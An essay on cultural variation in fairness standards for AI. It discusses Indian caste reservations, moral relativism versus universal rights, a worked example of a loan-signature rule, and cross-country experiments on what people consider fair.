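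Four of the judges in *Davinder Singh* also favoured excluding well-off families, known as the creamy layer, from the quotas for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. According to The Pioneer's *Creamy layer principle not applicable to quotas for SCs, STs* (2026), the government opposed this in August 2026 and said that income-based preferences would first need a thorough study of who benefits. A rich Dalit can still suffer insults and discrimination, which is a good reason to keep protecting her, but it is less clear that her son needs a reserved college place more than a labourer's son does. The boundary is uncertain even for OBCs. The New Indian Express' *SC reaffirms stand on OBC creamy layer criteria, says no prospective application* (2026) reports the Supreme Court's ruling that a parent's salary from a private firm or state-owned company cannot by itself exclude a family.

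Scheduled Caste status also depends on religion. Under a presidential order of 1950, as later amended, only Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists can hold it. The India Forum's *Imagined Belonging* (2026) criticises a March 2026 ruling against Chinthada Anand, a Madiga and Christian pastor who said that attackers had beaten him and abused him by his caste name. The court held that his Christianity had "eclipsed" his caste status, so he could not use the law that protects Scheduled Castes from such attacks. A company that uses official certificates to test its software for caste bias will miss people like him, even though others may still recognise their caste and abuse them for it.

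### The 2027 caste count

Indian governments have argued over these categories using very old figures. The last census to publish a full count of castes was in 1931, and censuses since independence have counted only Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. The 2027 census will include a question about caste for everyone. *Census 2027* (Ranjan, 2026) gives 25 January to 28 February as the dates for the main door-to-door count, which began early, on 1 December 2026, in Uttar Pradesh and three other states.

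The dispute is about how to record the answers. Sharma (2026), in *The OBC conundrum in India's Census 2027*, explains that enumerators will write down the caste of people outside the Scheduled Castes and Tribes in each person's own words, without a list to choose from. Other Backward Classes (OBC) is a policy category, not a caste name, so officials will have to match each answer to the national and state lists of backward classes. A 2011 survey also let people name their own castes and produced about 4.6 million different names, many of them spelling variants, surnames or clan names. The government never published the caste results.

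Opposition politicians have asked why enumerators won't have prepared caste lists for each state. Baudh (2026) predicts in *Census 2027 will count caste* that the data will be unusable and that OBC and general castes will remain invisible in it. That may be too pessimistic, because software can now match variant spellings much better than in 2011. But the software could make more mistakes with small castes whose names resemble those of larger ones, and those mistakes could affect the size of quotas.

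The count will be of limited use to auditors. A good caste count would give them a population to compare with, but it would not tell a bank the caste of its applicants, since the law keeps individual census answers confidential. *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* (Bhatt, Dev and colleagues, 2022), which also found caste bias in a language model, notes that no authoritative source lists India's thousands of caste identities and that India has no equivalent of the American census data linking surnames to race.

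### Are reservations restorative?

Some papers on fairness in AI describe reservations as restorative justice. Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *Cultural Re-contextualization of Fairness Research in Language Technologies in India*, contrast Western ideas of fairness, including Rawls's, with an Indian philosophy "rooted in social restorative justice", with reservations as the example. They cite *Annihilation of Caste* in support, but the remedy for caste in that book is intermarriage and the rejection of scripture, and it contains very little about quotas. They also list religious minorities among the beneficiaries, although national reservations do not cover religious minorities as such.

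Nothing in the eight-seat example resembles a restorative conference. The college never asks the applicant at rank 15 who has hurt her or what she needs, and nobody admits responsibility. The applicants at ranks 7 and 8 lose their seats even though they may never have mistreated a Dalit.

There is still a case for the label, because reservations respond to a historic wrong and are partly meant to change how people treat one another. Simon Chauchard (2014) studied villages in Rajasthan where the law had reserved the post of council head for a Scheduled Caste member. Villagers from dominant castes still held low opinions of Dalits, but they thought discrimination less acceptable to their neighbours and were less inclined to discriminate themselves. Ambedkar would have recognised this as a small step towards fraternity. Reservations can also stigmatise the people who use them. Véronique Gille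 (2013), cited by Aygün and Turhan, found that among equally wealthy OBC families, those from castes with higher standing in their village were less likely to apply for reservations in education.

Untouchables and caste Hindus had something like a meeting in 1932. The British government had offered untouchables separate electorates, in which they alone would choose some of their representatives, and Gandhi, who was in prison, began a fast against the plan. Ambedkar negotiated with caste Hindu leaders and gave up the separate electorates in return for many more reserved seats, which all voters would fill. The resulting Poona Pact is the closest reservations have come to a settlement between the two sides. But a facilitator would not accept an agreement reached this way, because Ambedkar later said he had acted under pressure, since higher-caste Hindus might have taken revenge on untouchables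 if Gandhi had died.

In *Competing Equalities* (1984), the American legal scholar Marc Galanter called the policy "compensatory discrimination". "Compensatory" fits better because the state does use reservations to make up for exclusion that earlier governments allowed or enforced. But compensation normally depends on how much someone has lost. Under reservations, a Dalit judge's daughter may get a seat, while a Dalit who fails the exam gets nothing from the college, however badly her village has treated her.

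Reservations also have a distributive side. The constitution allows them in public jobs for backward classes that the state considers under-represented there, a test based on present shares. In August 2026 the government told the Supreme Court that reservations aim to promote social equality, overcome historical disadvantage and discrimination, and widen participation in education and public employment, according to Prokerala's *Centre opposes plea for creamy layer in SC/ST quota* (2026). The EWS quota has no connection with past wrongs. Reservations as a whole are a distributive rule, though for Dalits and Adivasis the main reasons for it are compensation and protection from continuing discrimination. Indian experts who support reservations may have any of these reasons in mind.

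The label matters because a company that adds a caste quota to its hiring software might believe it has provided restorative justice, and so offer no recourse to the Dalit engineers the software wrongly rejected last year.

A restorative process relies on the community to support the person harmed, but in Ambedkar's account of the village, the community was often doing the harm. Any restorative process for caste would have to deal with this objection. India's main law against caste violence, passed in 1989, instead uses special courts, prison sentences and relief payments to victims. A Dalit labourer who has to work next week for the man who beat him may well prefer an outside judge to a meeting with his neighbours.

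## Should fairness standards follow local beliefs?

A Dalit labourer who prefers an outside judge to his neighbours wants a standard that his village may not share. Many writers on AI outside the West recommend nearly the opposite, that designers should let each society define fairness for itself. This advice often runs together three claims:

- **Descriptive relativism**: people in different societies disagree deeply about what is fair.
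- **Moral relativism**: what is fair differs between societies, because a moral judgement is true or false only relative to the standards of some group.
- **Non-imposition**: outsiders should not impose their standards on a society that doesn't share them.

### From disagreement to relativism

Suppose people in one district think a wife may borrow money on her own, and people in the next district think she needs her husband's consent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) explains, philosophers generally agree that moral relativism does not follow directly from such a disagreement. One district may be wrong. Or the two may share a principle but differ in their circumstances, for example if courts in only one of them make husbands pay their wives' debts. A sceptic would add that there may be no moral truth about the matter.

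A relativist therefore has to show that neither side has made a mistake and that no amount of information or argument would settle the disagreement. Philosophers such as Gilbert Harman and David B. Wong have tried to show this, but a survey can't, because it only measures how much people disagree.

Moral relativists also have to decide whose standards count. A woman in the stricter district belongs to a village, a religion, a country and perhaps a savings club, and these groups may disagree about her loan. If the majority view in the district determined what was right, she would be wrong whenever she disagreed with it, and Ambedkar's attack on caste would have been mistaken until most people around him agreed. Relativists can avoid this result by saying that moral truth depends on a society's deeper standards, which the majority may have misunderstood. That theory is better, but it means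 a designer can't find out what is fair by polling people.

In 1947, while the United Nations was debating universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that nobody could show one culture's values to be better than another's. If moral judgements are true only relative to a group, so is the conclusion many people draw from such views, that societies should leave each other alone. That conclusion could be false in an empire whose standards favoured conquest. Anyone who thinks colonialism was wrong regardless of what the colonisers believed is making a universal moral claim.

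David Wong once tried to connect relativism with tolerance by adding the principle that you may interfere with people only if you could justify it to them, supposing they were rational and well informed. If moral relativism is true, you could justify interference less often, so the principle would forbid more of it. But the principle is itself a moral claim, and Wong derived it from Kant, who was not a relativist. People who reject relativism can also be cautious about interfering, because they may think the consent rule is wrong and still expect a foreign company to make things worse by attacking it.

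### The case for local standards

The best arguments for local standards are that people should be able to accept the rules they have to live under, and that a farmer in Zambia has no vote on a cut-off score that an engineer chose in California. Neither argument depends on moral relativism.

Local people also know which harms matter. In *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) asked 14 experts in 10 countries, including Bangladesh, Ghana and Jamaica, to define fairness, privacy and other common AI values from their own cultural context. One objected that "you can't call it fair if people cannot even access it". For example, a lender could satisfy equal opportunity among its applicants and still exclude everyone without a smartphone. Another expert described farmers who became uneasy about sharing their data because nobody could explain how an app predicted rain.

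These are experts' views, and only 14 of the 62 people the researchers identified completed an interview. The country labels may also contain mistakes, since the paper attributes a remark about how "we" talk in Māori culture to a participant from Bangladesh. The interviews are better evidence of people applying shared values differently than of people holding different values. Nobody quoted in the paper rejects fairness or privacy, and one expert called it misleading to assume that marginalised communities don't value privacy.

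Imported standards can also serve the interests of those who export them. A company can write a fairness test, use it to assess its own product and advertise the passing result abroad. Governments have similar motives. In *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, Coeckelbergh (2025) observes that the United States and the European Union invoke human rights in their competition with China, which emphasises social stability and rejects Western approaches.

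Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026), in *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?*, call fairness "a cultural construct" that people sometimes interpret in irreconcilable ways. They argue that testers measure software against Western ideals and then present passing the test as universal progress. They acknowledge that replacing those ideals would be hard because communities want different things. For example, a test that requires developers to disclose everything about a model could expose knowledge that a community owns and keeps private.

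Barcomb and colleagues also want evaluators to recognise a right to refuse automated decisions altogether. Some communities object to a system's existence, perhaps because of the energy it uses, and a fairer version would not satisfy them. Barcomb and colleagues say little about how the right would work. In lending, it would require at least a human loan officer offering similar terms, or borrowers who refused the model would go without the loan. It also matters who holds the right. If a village council refuses for everyone, it takes the lender's app away from women whose only other choice is the moneylender.

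The right to refuse is hard to defend if fairness is only a cultural construct, because the right has to apply even where the majority sees no need for it. Those are the places where it would protect people best. Barcomb and colleagues also condemn the low pay of data labellers in poorer countries, which is reasonable but assumes that exploiting workers is wrong whatever the local custom.

### The case for common standards

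In the 1990s several Asian governments and politicians, notably Singapore's former prime minister Lee Kuan Yew, argued that Asian values put order and discipline ahead of individual freedom. Sen (1997), in *Human Rights and Asian Values*, replied that Asia has about 60% of the world's people and no single set of values. In the third century BCE the Indian emperor Ashoka had inscriptions carved across his empire asking his subjects to respect one another's sects. In the 1590s, while the Inquisition was active in Europe, the Mughal emperor Akbar decreed that anyone could change religion. Confucius, whom defenders of Asian values liked to cite, advised telling a ruler the truth even if it offended him.

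Sen also denied that the West has believed in equal freedom since ancient times. Aristotle valued freedom but excluded women and slaves from it, and the idea that everyone should have it is recent everywhere. The history of banking supports him. French wives needed their husbands' permission to open a bank account until 1965, and American lenders often demanded a husband's signature until Congress banned credit discrimination by sex and marital status in 1974.

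Lee's practical argument was that authoritarian government helps poor countries grow. Sen answered that Lee had chosen his examples selectively, and that Botswana, a democracy, was then among the world's fastest-growing countries. He added that no independent democracy with a fairly free press had ever had a substantial famine, because people there can complain and governments have to respond. The same reasoning applies to welfare software. If families can't protest when the software removes them from a ration list, officials may never learn of its mistakes.

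Examples from history can support almost any view of Asia, and Sen admits that Akbar's tolerance had limits. If a young Hindu woman left home for a Muslim lover, Akbar wanted her returned to her father by force. Sen's best reply is that the people whose rights are in dispute are themselves Asians, so the West's crimes cannot cancel their claims. This would hold even if no Asian emperor had been tolerant.

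The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong applied the dispute to AI in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020). He describes how people can use culture to excuse harm, by claiming either that the local culture does not value something, such as privacy, or that it has a conflicting value, such as approval of state intervention. A police force that wanted to track everyone's phone could make either claim. But he also criticises supporters of human rights for neglecting culture, and argues that their approach needs cultural values both to be philosophically complete and to work in practice.

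In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) propose human rights as a shared basis for choosing the values in AI systems. They regard these rights as necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI. In response to the criticism that human rights are Western, they point out that the committee that drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) included members from China, Chile, Lebanon and India. The Indian delegate Hansa Mehta is widely credited with changing "all men are born free and equal" to "all human beings". But much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote. The paper's more convincing argument is that anticolonial movements, Indigenous peoples and protesters in the Arab Spring later claimed these rights for themselves.

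Human rights also come with treaties, courts and monitoring bodies, which fairness metrics lack. But human rights are too general to settle many design questions. A lender can't work out from a right against discrimination whether to use equal opportunity or demographic parity, and Coeckelbergh cites research showing that people have appealed to human dignity both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly. *AI & Global Governance* (Canca, 2019) argues for similar reasons that the Universal Declaration can't replace ethics. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that human rights law also protects cultural life, so a husband could invoke rights to defend the consent rule.

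### Ideas with a colonial past

The Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, of Cornell University, objects to judging ideas by where they came from. In *Against Decolonisation* (2022), he supports decolonisation as political and economic self-government but opposes extending it into a demand that formerly colonised people give up every idea or institution with a trace of the colonial past. Nyamnjoh (2024) explains in a review that Táíwò finds this demand condescending because it treats an African who adopts a foreign idea as the victim of a colonial mentality. Táíwò also criticises colonialism, arguing in a Times Higher Education interview, *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò*, that it "subverted modernity in Africa".

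By Táíwò's reasoning, an African regulator should judge the equal opportunity metric by whether it helps find people whom lenders wrongly refuse, regardless of where its inventors lived. Rejecting ideas for their colonial origin can also have odd results. In southern Africa, Roman-Dutch law, which Europeans brought, gave husbands legal power over their wives' contracts. Namibia abolished this power in 1996 and Botswana in 2004. Someone who rejected everything colonial would have to reject both that power and the metric that could reveal its effects.

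Nyamnjoh complains that the writers Táíwò discusses most openly, Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o and Kwasi Wiredu, don't hold the extreme view Táíwò attacks, though Nyamnjoh agrees that other people do. Critics of fairness metrics can be misread in the same way. Barcomb and colleagues want communities to help write the tests, which is different from rejecting every test with a Western author. Táíwò defends people who choose an idea for themselves. A woman whose bank bought scoring software with a built-in American threshold didn't choose that threshold, so the vendor can't use his argument as a reason not to consult her.

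### A few requirements, met in different ways

Several philosophers accept some universal standards and leave the rest to each society. Martha Nussbaum argues that everyone has to deal with fear, bodily appetite and the sharing of resources, and that there are better and worse ways to do so, though the details may depend on local practice. David Wong came to a similar view from relativism. He thinks that any adequate morality has to promote cooperation and allow individuals to flourish, but that more than one morality can do this.

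Charles Ess and Rafael Capurro, writing on the ethics of information technology, hope that cultures can find common ground through dialogue. Coeckelbergh likes this idea but doubts that current politics allows much of it. As a fallback, he suggests that governments might agree on a few rules for AI out of self-interest, to avoid conflict.

For lending, the universal minimum might be that no adult needs another adult's permission to get a loan, and that anyone refused can have the decision reviewed. Lenders could meet these requirements in different ways. The reviewer might be a bank officer in one place and a committee from a women's savings group in another. Lenders could also avoid interest where borrowers' religion forbids it.

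Agreement on the minimum depends largely on how specific it is. Both districts would accept "treat borrowers with respect", because each could read its own view into it. But many people in the stricter district would reject a rule against requiring permission, because it forbids something specific. Anyone who holds the middle view therefore still has to defend its few universal requirements against people who disagree.

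### A wife who wants a loan

A lender in the stricter district uses a model to score loan applicants. One hundred married men and 100 married women apply, and 60 in each group would repay. If the lender used only the model's score, it would approve 54 of those 60 in each group. But it turns away any wife without her husband's signature. Only 40 of the 60 women who would repay have one, and the lender approves 36 of them. The table compares this rule with three others, assuming 50 of the 60 men who would repay could get their wives' signatures if required.

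| Rule | Men who would repay: approved | Women who would repay: approved |
|---|---|---|
| Wives need a signature | 54 of 60 (90%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Wives need a signature, and men need a higher score | 36 of 60 (60%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Both husbands and wives need a signature | 45 of 60 (75%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Nobody needs a signature | 54 of 60 (90%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |

Requiring a higher score from men satisfies equal opportunity, but it helps no women, and 18 men lose their loans. Athena Infonomics, a consultancy, notes that some microfinance lenders ask both spouses to sign. In the example, this requirement leaves a gap between men and women even though it applies to both, because husbands can get a signature more easily than wives can.

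A rule can have majority support even when most of the people it restricts reject it. A supporter of local standards might cite a survey in which 750 of 1,000 adults in the district say that a wife needs her husband's consent to borrow. The 750 include 450 of the 500 men and 300 of the 500 women, but only 60 of the 200 women who wanted a loan in the past year. The rule restricts wives who want to borrow, so their opposition weakens the main argument for local standards, which was that people should be able to accept the rules they live under.

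Husbands could answer that they have a stake too, since a collector may take the family's goats if a wife defaults. That risk is a good reason to stop collectors from taking property that isn't hers, but a poor reason to give husbands a veto over wives' loans, because wives face the same risk from their husbands' loans and have no veto.

Local knowledge is more useful here than local opinion. According to Athena Infonomics, lenders defend the signature as protection for women whose husbands take the money and leave them with the debt. Residents might also warn that a husband could see a text message about the loan on a shared phone and beat his wife. An engineer abroad might delete the signature box without thinking of either danger. After talking to local women, she could have each loan paid into an account that only the borrower controls, and let the borrower choose how the lender contacts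 her.

The rule requiring a husband's signature clearly fails the human-rights standard. The United Nations convention on discrimination against women (1979) gives women the same right as men to bank loans and other credit. It also obliges governments to change customs based on the supposed inferiority of either sex. But the convention binds only governments and doesn't tell engineers how to comply. Even without a signature box, a model trained on the lender's old decisions might use other signs of a husband's approval, such as a phone registered in his name, so someone would have to test for that.

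The middle view seems to handle the case best. No wife would need permission, but any wife could ask the lender to include her husband, so the 300 women who accept the custom could still follow it. The lender would have to offer the same terms either way and ask each wife in private whether she wants her husband included, since he could order her to include him.

Women's current behavior is weak evidence of what they would choose. *Many Women Entrepreneurs in Small-Town India Still Need Male Help* (Women Entrepreneurs Review, 2025) reports a survey by Tide, which sells financial services to small businesses. The survey found that 52% of the women relied on male relatives to get loans. Some may prefer to involve their families, but others may have found that banks won't deal with them alone.

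### Who may speak for the district?

A lender that consults "the community" will probably meet the council head, a priest and the owner of the biggest shop. These people may honestly report what most people think, but the group is unlikely to include a woman who wants to borrow without telling her husband. Oguine and colleagues point out that people struggling to meet basic needs have little time for discussions about AI. An agreement dominated by a few powerful people doesn't obviously have authority over everyone else, even if the others went along with it.

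Governments that claim to speak for a culture have their own interest in whether fairness standards follow local beliefs. The Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996) warns that a state that decides what its culture is can dismiss local campaigners as traitors to that culture. India ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women in 1993, but declared that it would apply the article on changing customs in line with its policy of not interfering in any community's personal affairs "without its initiative and consent". The declaration doesn't specify whose consent counts as the community's. If the consent of the men who run a community's institutions is enough, the women the article is meant to protect may have no say.

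A lender could improve its consultation by interviewing people separately, paying them for their time, and reporting the answers of the people a rule restricts before it reports the overall average. It should also publish the objections that were overruled. A wife would still have less power than the council head, but he would find it harder to claim that she agrees with him.

Nobody has to speak for the district on the loan itself, because each wife can decide whether to involve her husband. Other decisions affect everyone at once. A *hapū* can't let a lender study its shared records and also keep them private, and a state has to settle on one list of castes for its quotas. In such cases a group may have to decide by majority, and outvoted members will need someone outside the group to appeal to.

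## Experiments and surveys on what people in different countries call fair

To find out whether ideas of fairness differ between countries, economists and psychologists have given people in many places the same decision to make. The largest experiment of this kind is *Fairness Across the World*, which Almås, Cappelen and colleagues released as a working paper in 2025 and published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026. Its figures for individual countries are less clear-cut than the contrast Almås has drawn between Western and non-Western societies.

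### Two workers and six dollars

In 2018 the polling company Gallup asked about 65,000 people in 60 countries whether to redistribute money between two workers. It interviewed at least 1,000 people in each country, with 3,000 in India and more than 3,600 in China. The workers had been hired through an online marketplace to do a job, and one had earned six dollars and the other nothing. Each person interviewed could leave the money alone or move some of it. Economists call this person a spectator, because she decides about other people's money and gains nothing herself. Almås and colleagues matched every spectator with an actual pair of workers, so the choice was real, and they adjusted the sum to local prices.

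Each spectator was randomly assigned to one of three situations. In the first, a lottery had decided which worker got the money. In the second, the money had gone to the more productive worker. The third also used a lottery, but half of any money the spectator moved would be lost.

| Situation | Leave it alone | Move some | Make it equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck, or merit | $6 and $0 | $4.50 and $1.50 | $3 and $3 |
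| Luck, with a cost | $6 and $0 | $3.60 and $1.20 | $2 and $2 |

The economists scored each choice by dividing the difference between the two incomes by their total. Leaving the money alone gives a score of 1, moving some of it gives 0.5, and making the incomes equal gives 0. With two people, this score is equivalent to the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality.

Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* gives the worldwide averages for the inequality spectators accepted as 0.366 when luck decided the winner, 0.678 when merit did, and 0.417 when luck did but redistribution destroyed half of the transferred money. Spectators accepted almost twice as much inequality when the winner had worked better, while the loss of money made little difference to them. Most people apparently don't share economists' long-held view that waste is the main objection to redistribution.

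Because the situations were assigned at random, the jump from 0.366 to 0.678 almost certainly comes from the reason for the inequality. An ordinary opinion poll can't establish that. But nobody can assign nationality at random, so the experiment doesn't explain why people in one country choose differently from people in another.

### Egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians

Almås and colleagues use the choices to estimate how many people in a country hold each of three views:

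- **Egalitarian**: inequality is unfair whether it comes from luck or from performance.
- **Meritocratic**: inequality from performance is fair, but inequality from luck is unfair.
- **Libertarian**: both are fair, as long as the procedure was fair.

Each spectator faced either the lottery situation or the merit situation, so the economists can't tell which view a particular person holds. They work out the shares by subtraction, as Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Attitudes to inequality*. Suppose 30% of a country's spectators in the merit situation split the money equally, and 25% of those in the lottery situation leave some inequality. Then 30% are egalitarians and 25% are libertarians. The other 45% are meritocrats, because 70% accept inequality when one worker did better and only 25% accept it when one was just lucky.

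Bertil Tungodden, one of the economists, said in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that the libertarian view was the most common in India and China. He added that Norway "isn't an egalitarian country, it's a meritocratic country". *Luck or merit?*, a 2026 press release on AlphaGalileo from the University of Zurich, where Almås works, reports that a majority in both India and China opposed redistributing gains from luck.

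Il Sole 24 Ore instead reports that 35–40% of people in China and parts of East Asia accept inequality from luck, short of a majority. The Zurich account is probably more reliable because it comes from the lead researcher's own university. The newspaper's worldwide shares also look wrong. It classes just under 20% of people as libertarians, but no spectator can score above 1, so an average score of 0.366 after a lottery means that at least 36.6% left some inequality. The 20% figure could be right only if libertarians were defined more narrowly, for example as people who moved no money at all.

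In an earlier experiment in the United States and Norway, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found that Americans accepted significantly more inequality than Norwegians in identical situations. The two countries had similar shares of meritocrats. The main difference was that the United States had many more libertarians and Norway many more egalitarians.

An early presentation of the 60-country results (2020) ranks every country. In the table below, 1st means the least inequality or the smallest gap.

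| Country | Inequality left after a lottery | Inequality left when one worker did better | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1st | 9th | 57th |
| United States | 28th | 57th | 50th |
| India | 58th | 36th | 1st |
| China | 60th | 58th | 2nd |

India and China both have a very small gap. Spectators in both countries left a great deal of inequality after a lottery. When one worker had earned the money, Chinese spectators still left a great deal, but Indian spectators were near the middle of the table. A company that used the small gap to design a single "Asian" standard of fairness would miss this difference.

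The rest of the ranking only loosely fits a contrast between Western and other countries. Jordanians and Egyptians accepted less inequality from luck than Australians or the French. Ethiopians and Malawians accepted less than Americans, who accepted less than Germans, Spaniards and Czechs. Jordan, Turkey and Egypt also had a larger gap than the United States between the inequality people accepted from luck and from merit. These are draft figures, and countries a few places apart may not differ, but Jordan and Czechia were far apart in the luck ranking, at 4th and 54th.

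Richer countries tend to have more meritocrats. The correlation between income per head and the share of meritocrats is 0.62, which is strong for this kind of research but leaves more than half of the variation between countries unexplained. Causation could run in either direction. People who live under meritocratic institutions may come to believe in them, or people who believe in merit may vote for such institutions.

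### Philosophy is a poor guide to the results

The philosophers' work alone would have been a poor basis for predicting the results in these countries. Chinese spectators barely distinguished the better worker from the luckier one, although China selected officials by examination for more than a thousand years and Joseph Chan's Confucian theory lets positions and pay follow merit. In South Africa, spectators left more inequality after a lottery than those in 49 other countries, despite the saying about giving away the second cow's milk, which might suggest a good deal of sharing.

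That doesn't refute either philosophy. Metz's ubuntu concerns people who share a way of life, and the two workers were strangers from an online marketplace. Both philosophies are also about how people should act, not how they do. But a designer can't infer from Metz what South Africans will accept, or from the South African average what ubuntu permits.

Country averages also hide large differences within a country. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026) gave a similar decision to business students at an Ivy League university, reasoning that such people go on to influence policy. The students left far more inequality than the average American, whether it came from luck or merit, and they cared much more about the cost of redistribution. Many fitted none of the three views. A bank that asked its own managers what Americans consider fair might therefore get a misleading answer.

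### Did Chinese spectators approve, or just not interfere?

A person who leaves the money alone may think the result is fair, or may feel that it isn't her place to change it. The experiment counts both as acceptance of inequality, which can badly distort the estimated shares.

In a hypothetical country of 20 egalitarians, 80 meritocrats and no libertarians, all 100 people would divide a lottery win equally if they acted on their views. But if half of each group won't touch other people's money, only 50 will divide it. When one worker has done better than another, only the ten egalitarians who are willing to act will make the incomes equal. By subtraction, the country then appears to have 10% egalitarians, 40% meritocrats and 50% libertarians, although it has no libertarians.

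Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024), in *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?*, tested whether something like this had happened in China. They gave the decision to students at elite universities in China and France in late 2022 and early 2023. Half the students saw one worker with 12 units of money and the other with none, while the rest saw a split of seven and five. If Chinese students simply liked large inequalities, they should have left the first split alone but had little reason to leave the second.

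The Chinese students left both alone more often than the French students did. Among the students who moved money, the Chinese gave the losing worker significantly more when a lottery had decided the outcome than when the other worker had performed better. In the unequal split, they also gave about as much as the French. Belguise and colleagues conclude that many Chinese students were reluctant to make a choice affecting other people, and suspect this comes from having little political say. The reluctance was strongest among students from working-class and farming families, and absent among those whose families had closer ties to private business.

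Belguise and colleagues dropped everyone who left a seven–five split alone. This removed people who were reluctant to change it, but also any libertarians, who would leave it alone too. They tried to address this weakness by adding situations in which merit was harder to judge, such as when one worker had better opportunities. Chinese students responded to those differences as much as French students did, which is some evidence that the belief that every inequality is fair is not widespread among them. The students were also an elite, whereas Gallup had interviewed a cross-section of the population.

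The way researchers present the options affects results elsewhere too. Belguise and colleagues cite an experiment in which significantly more spectators left the money alone when the researchers made that option more prominent. An app that asks users to approve a default setting could easily have the same problem, because the company may treat a user's failure to object as approval.

Even if Chinese spectators did approve, it isn't clear what they approved of. Tungodden notes that people in different cultures may understand "luck" differently, and that in some cultures people believe nothing happens by chance. Someone who thinks fate or God chose the winner has a reason to respect the outcome, which a Norwegian who sees only a random number lacks. The economists plan to study religion next.

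The kind of luck can also matter within one country. Yusof and Sartor ran experiments in the United States, France and China in which they randomly matched workers who had different skills with buyers who wanted particular skills. A worker could lose because no buyer wanted what she could do. Americans accepted this inequality more readily than inequality from a plain lottery, although the workers had no control over either, and the results in France and China pointed the same way.

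In a separate survey of a representative sample of Chinese people, covered by Science Norway, the researchers classed about 20% as libertarians, meaning people who think the government should not redistribute income at all. That share was larger than in the United States but far short of a majority. A spectator who lets a stranger keep six dollars in an experiment may still expect the state to tax the rich.

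### What children do with sweets

If children in different societies already disagree about fairness, the differences probably come partly from upbringing. *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (2015), by Peter Blake, Katherine McAuliffe and colleagues, studied 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair could accept or reject a division of sweets. If she rejected it, neither child got anything.

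By middle childhood, children in all seven societies tended to reject divisions that gave them one sweet and their partner four. Older children also tended to reject divisions that gave them four and their partner one, but only in Canada, the United States and Uganda.

Later writers sometimes shorten this result to the claim that Western children refuse to have more than others. That version is appealing because it matches the adult results, but it leaves out Uganda. Even the full result has to be interpreted carefully, because a child who refuses four sweets also takes away her partner's only one. A child in Peru or Senegal who accepts may think the division unfair and still prefer that her partner get something, or she may intend to share afterwards.

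Marie Schäfer, Daniel Haun and Michael Tomasello studied merit instead in *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere* (2015). Pairs of children in three societies did a joint task and then divided the rewards. German children divided them in proportion to what each child had produced. Samburu children, from a Kenyan herding society in which older people hold authority, did not take each child's contribution into account. Haiǁom children, from a traditionally hunter-gatherer society in Namibia, divided the rewards more equally than either of the other groups and gave merit only a little weight.

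The two African groups differed from each other as well as from the Germans. Both are small communities, so the results cannot be assumed to apply to schoolchildren in Nairobi or Windhoek.

Children's views change as they grow up, even in one country. Almås and colleagues report that most Norwegian children in the fifth grade are egalitarian, while from the seventh grade onwards most are meritocratic. At 15, those from the poorest and least educated families are more likely to be egalitarian than the rest. Experience also affects these views. An American trial assigned three- and four-year-olds at random, and more than two years later those who had gone to preschool were more egalitarian than a comparison group. In Kenya, researchers found some evidence that young women who did better at school because of an educational programme became more meritocratic.

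Given these findings, it is risky to treat a country's preferences as a fixed part of its culture. If a developer trained a welfare model to match a 2018 survey, people might have changed their minds by the time the government used the model.

*Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025), an article from the Norwegian business school where several of the economists work, describes a study in which over 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway decided whether to equalise payments between two children who had done the same task. Norwegians did so far more often. Tungodden says that Chinese adults accepted inequality from luck almost as much between five-year-olds as between adults. Because the study tested adults, it doesn't show what five-year-olds think, but it does suggest where they might learn their ideas.

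### Choosing a fairness metric

In *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024), Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues asked 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States to choose a fairness metric for several decisions. The options were demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and a simpler rule, quantitative parity, which selects the same number of people from each group regardless of its size.

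Suppose a school has 30 art prizes. In Group 1, 40 of the 200 pupils did outstanding work, and in Group 2, 10 of the 100 did. The table shows how the judges could meet each metric if they gave prizes to outstanding pupils first, and where that metric was the overall favourite.

| Metric | Prizes for Group 1 | Prizes for Group 2 | Favourite in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative parity | 15 | 15 | France |
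| Demographic parity | 20 (10% of pupils) | 10 (10% of pupils) | None of the four |
| Equal opportunity | 24 (60% of outstanding pupils) | 6 (60% of outstanding pupils) | Japan, United States |
| Equalised odds | 24 | 6 | China |

The last two give the same result here because under them every prize goes to an outstanding pupil. They would differ if the judges made mistakes, since equalised odds also requires pupils whose work was not outstanding to win at the same rate in both groups. Quantitative parity gives five prizes to such pupils in Group 2, while 25 outstanding pupils in Group 1 get no prize.

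The Japanese and Americans had the same favourite, while the French chose a different one, so the countries again don't divide into East and West. In China the favourite also changed with the decision people were considering, so a company that asked only about hiring could not safely use the answer for other decisions.

French participants' choice of quantitative parity may not show a strong preference, because they agreed with all the metrics to a similar degree. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that they may have slightly preferred it, found it the easiest to understand, or picked at random and landed on the option at the top. If they picked at random, the result reflects the order of the options. Researchers could check this by shuffling the options and by showing participants which people would win under each rule before asking them to choose.

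Any survey that asks people to choose between fairness metrics has a problem with whether they understand the options. The difference between equal opportunity and equalised odds takes about a page to explain, and respondents have perhaps a minute to answer. A majority for one of them therefore carries less authority than a vote on a familiar question might. The evidence would be better if people still chose the same metric after seeing the mistakes it allows.

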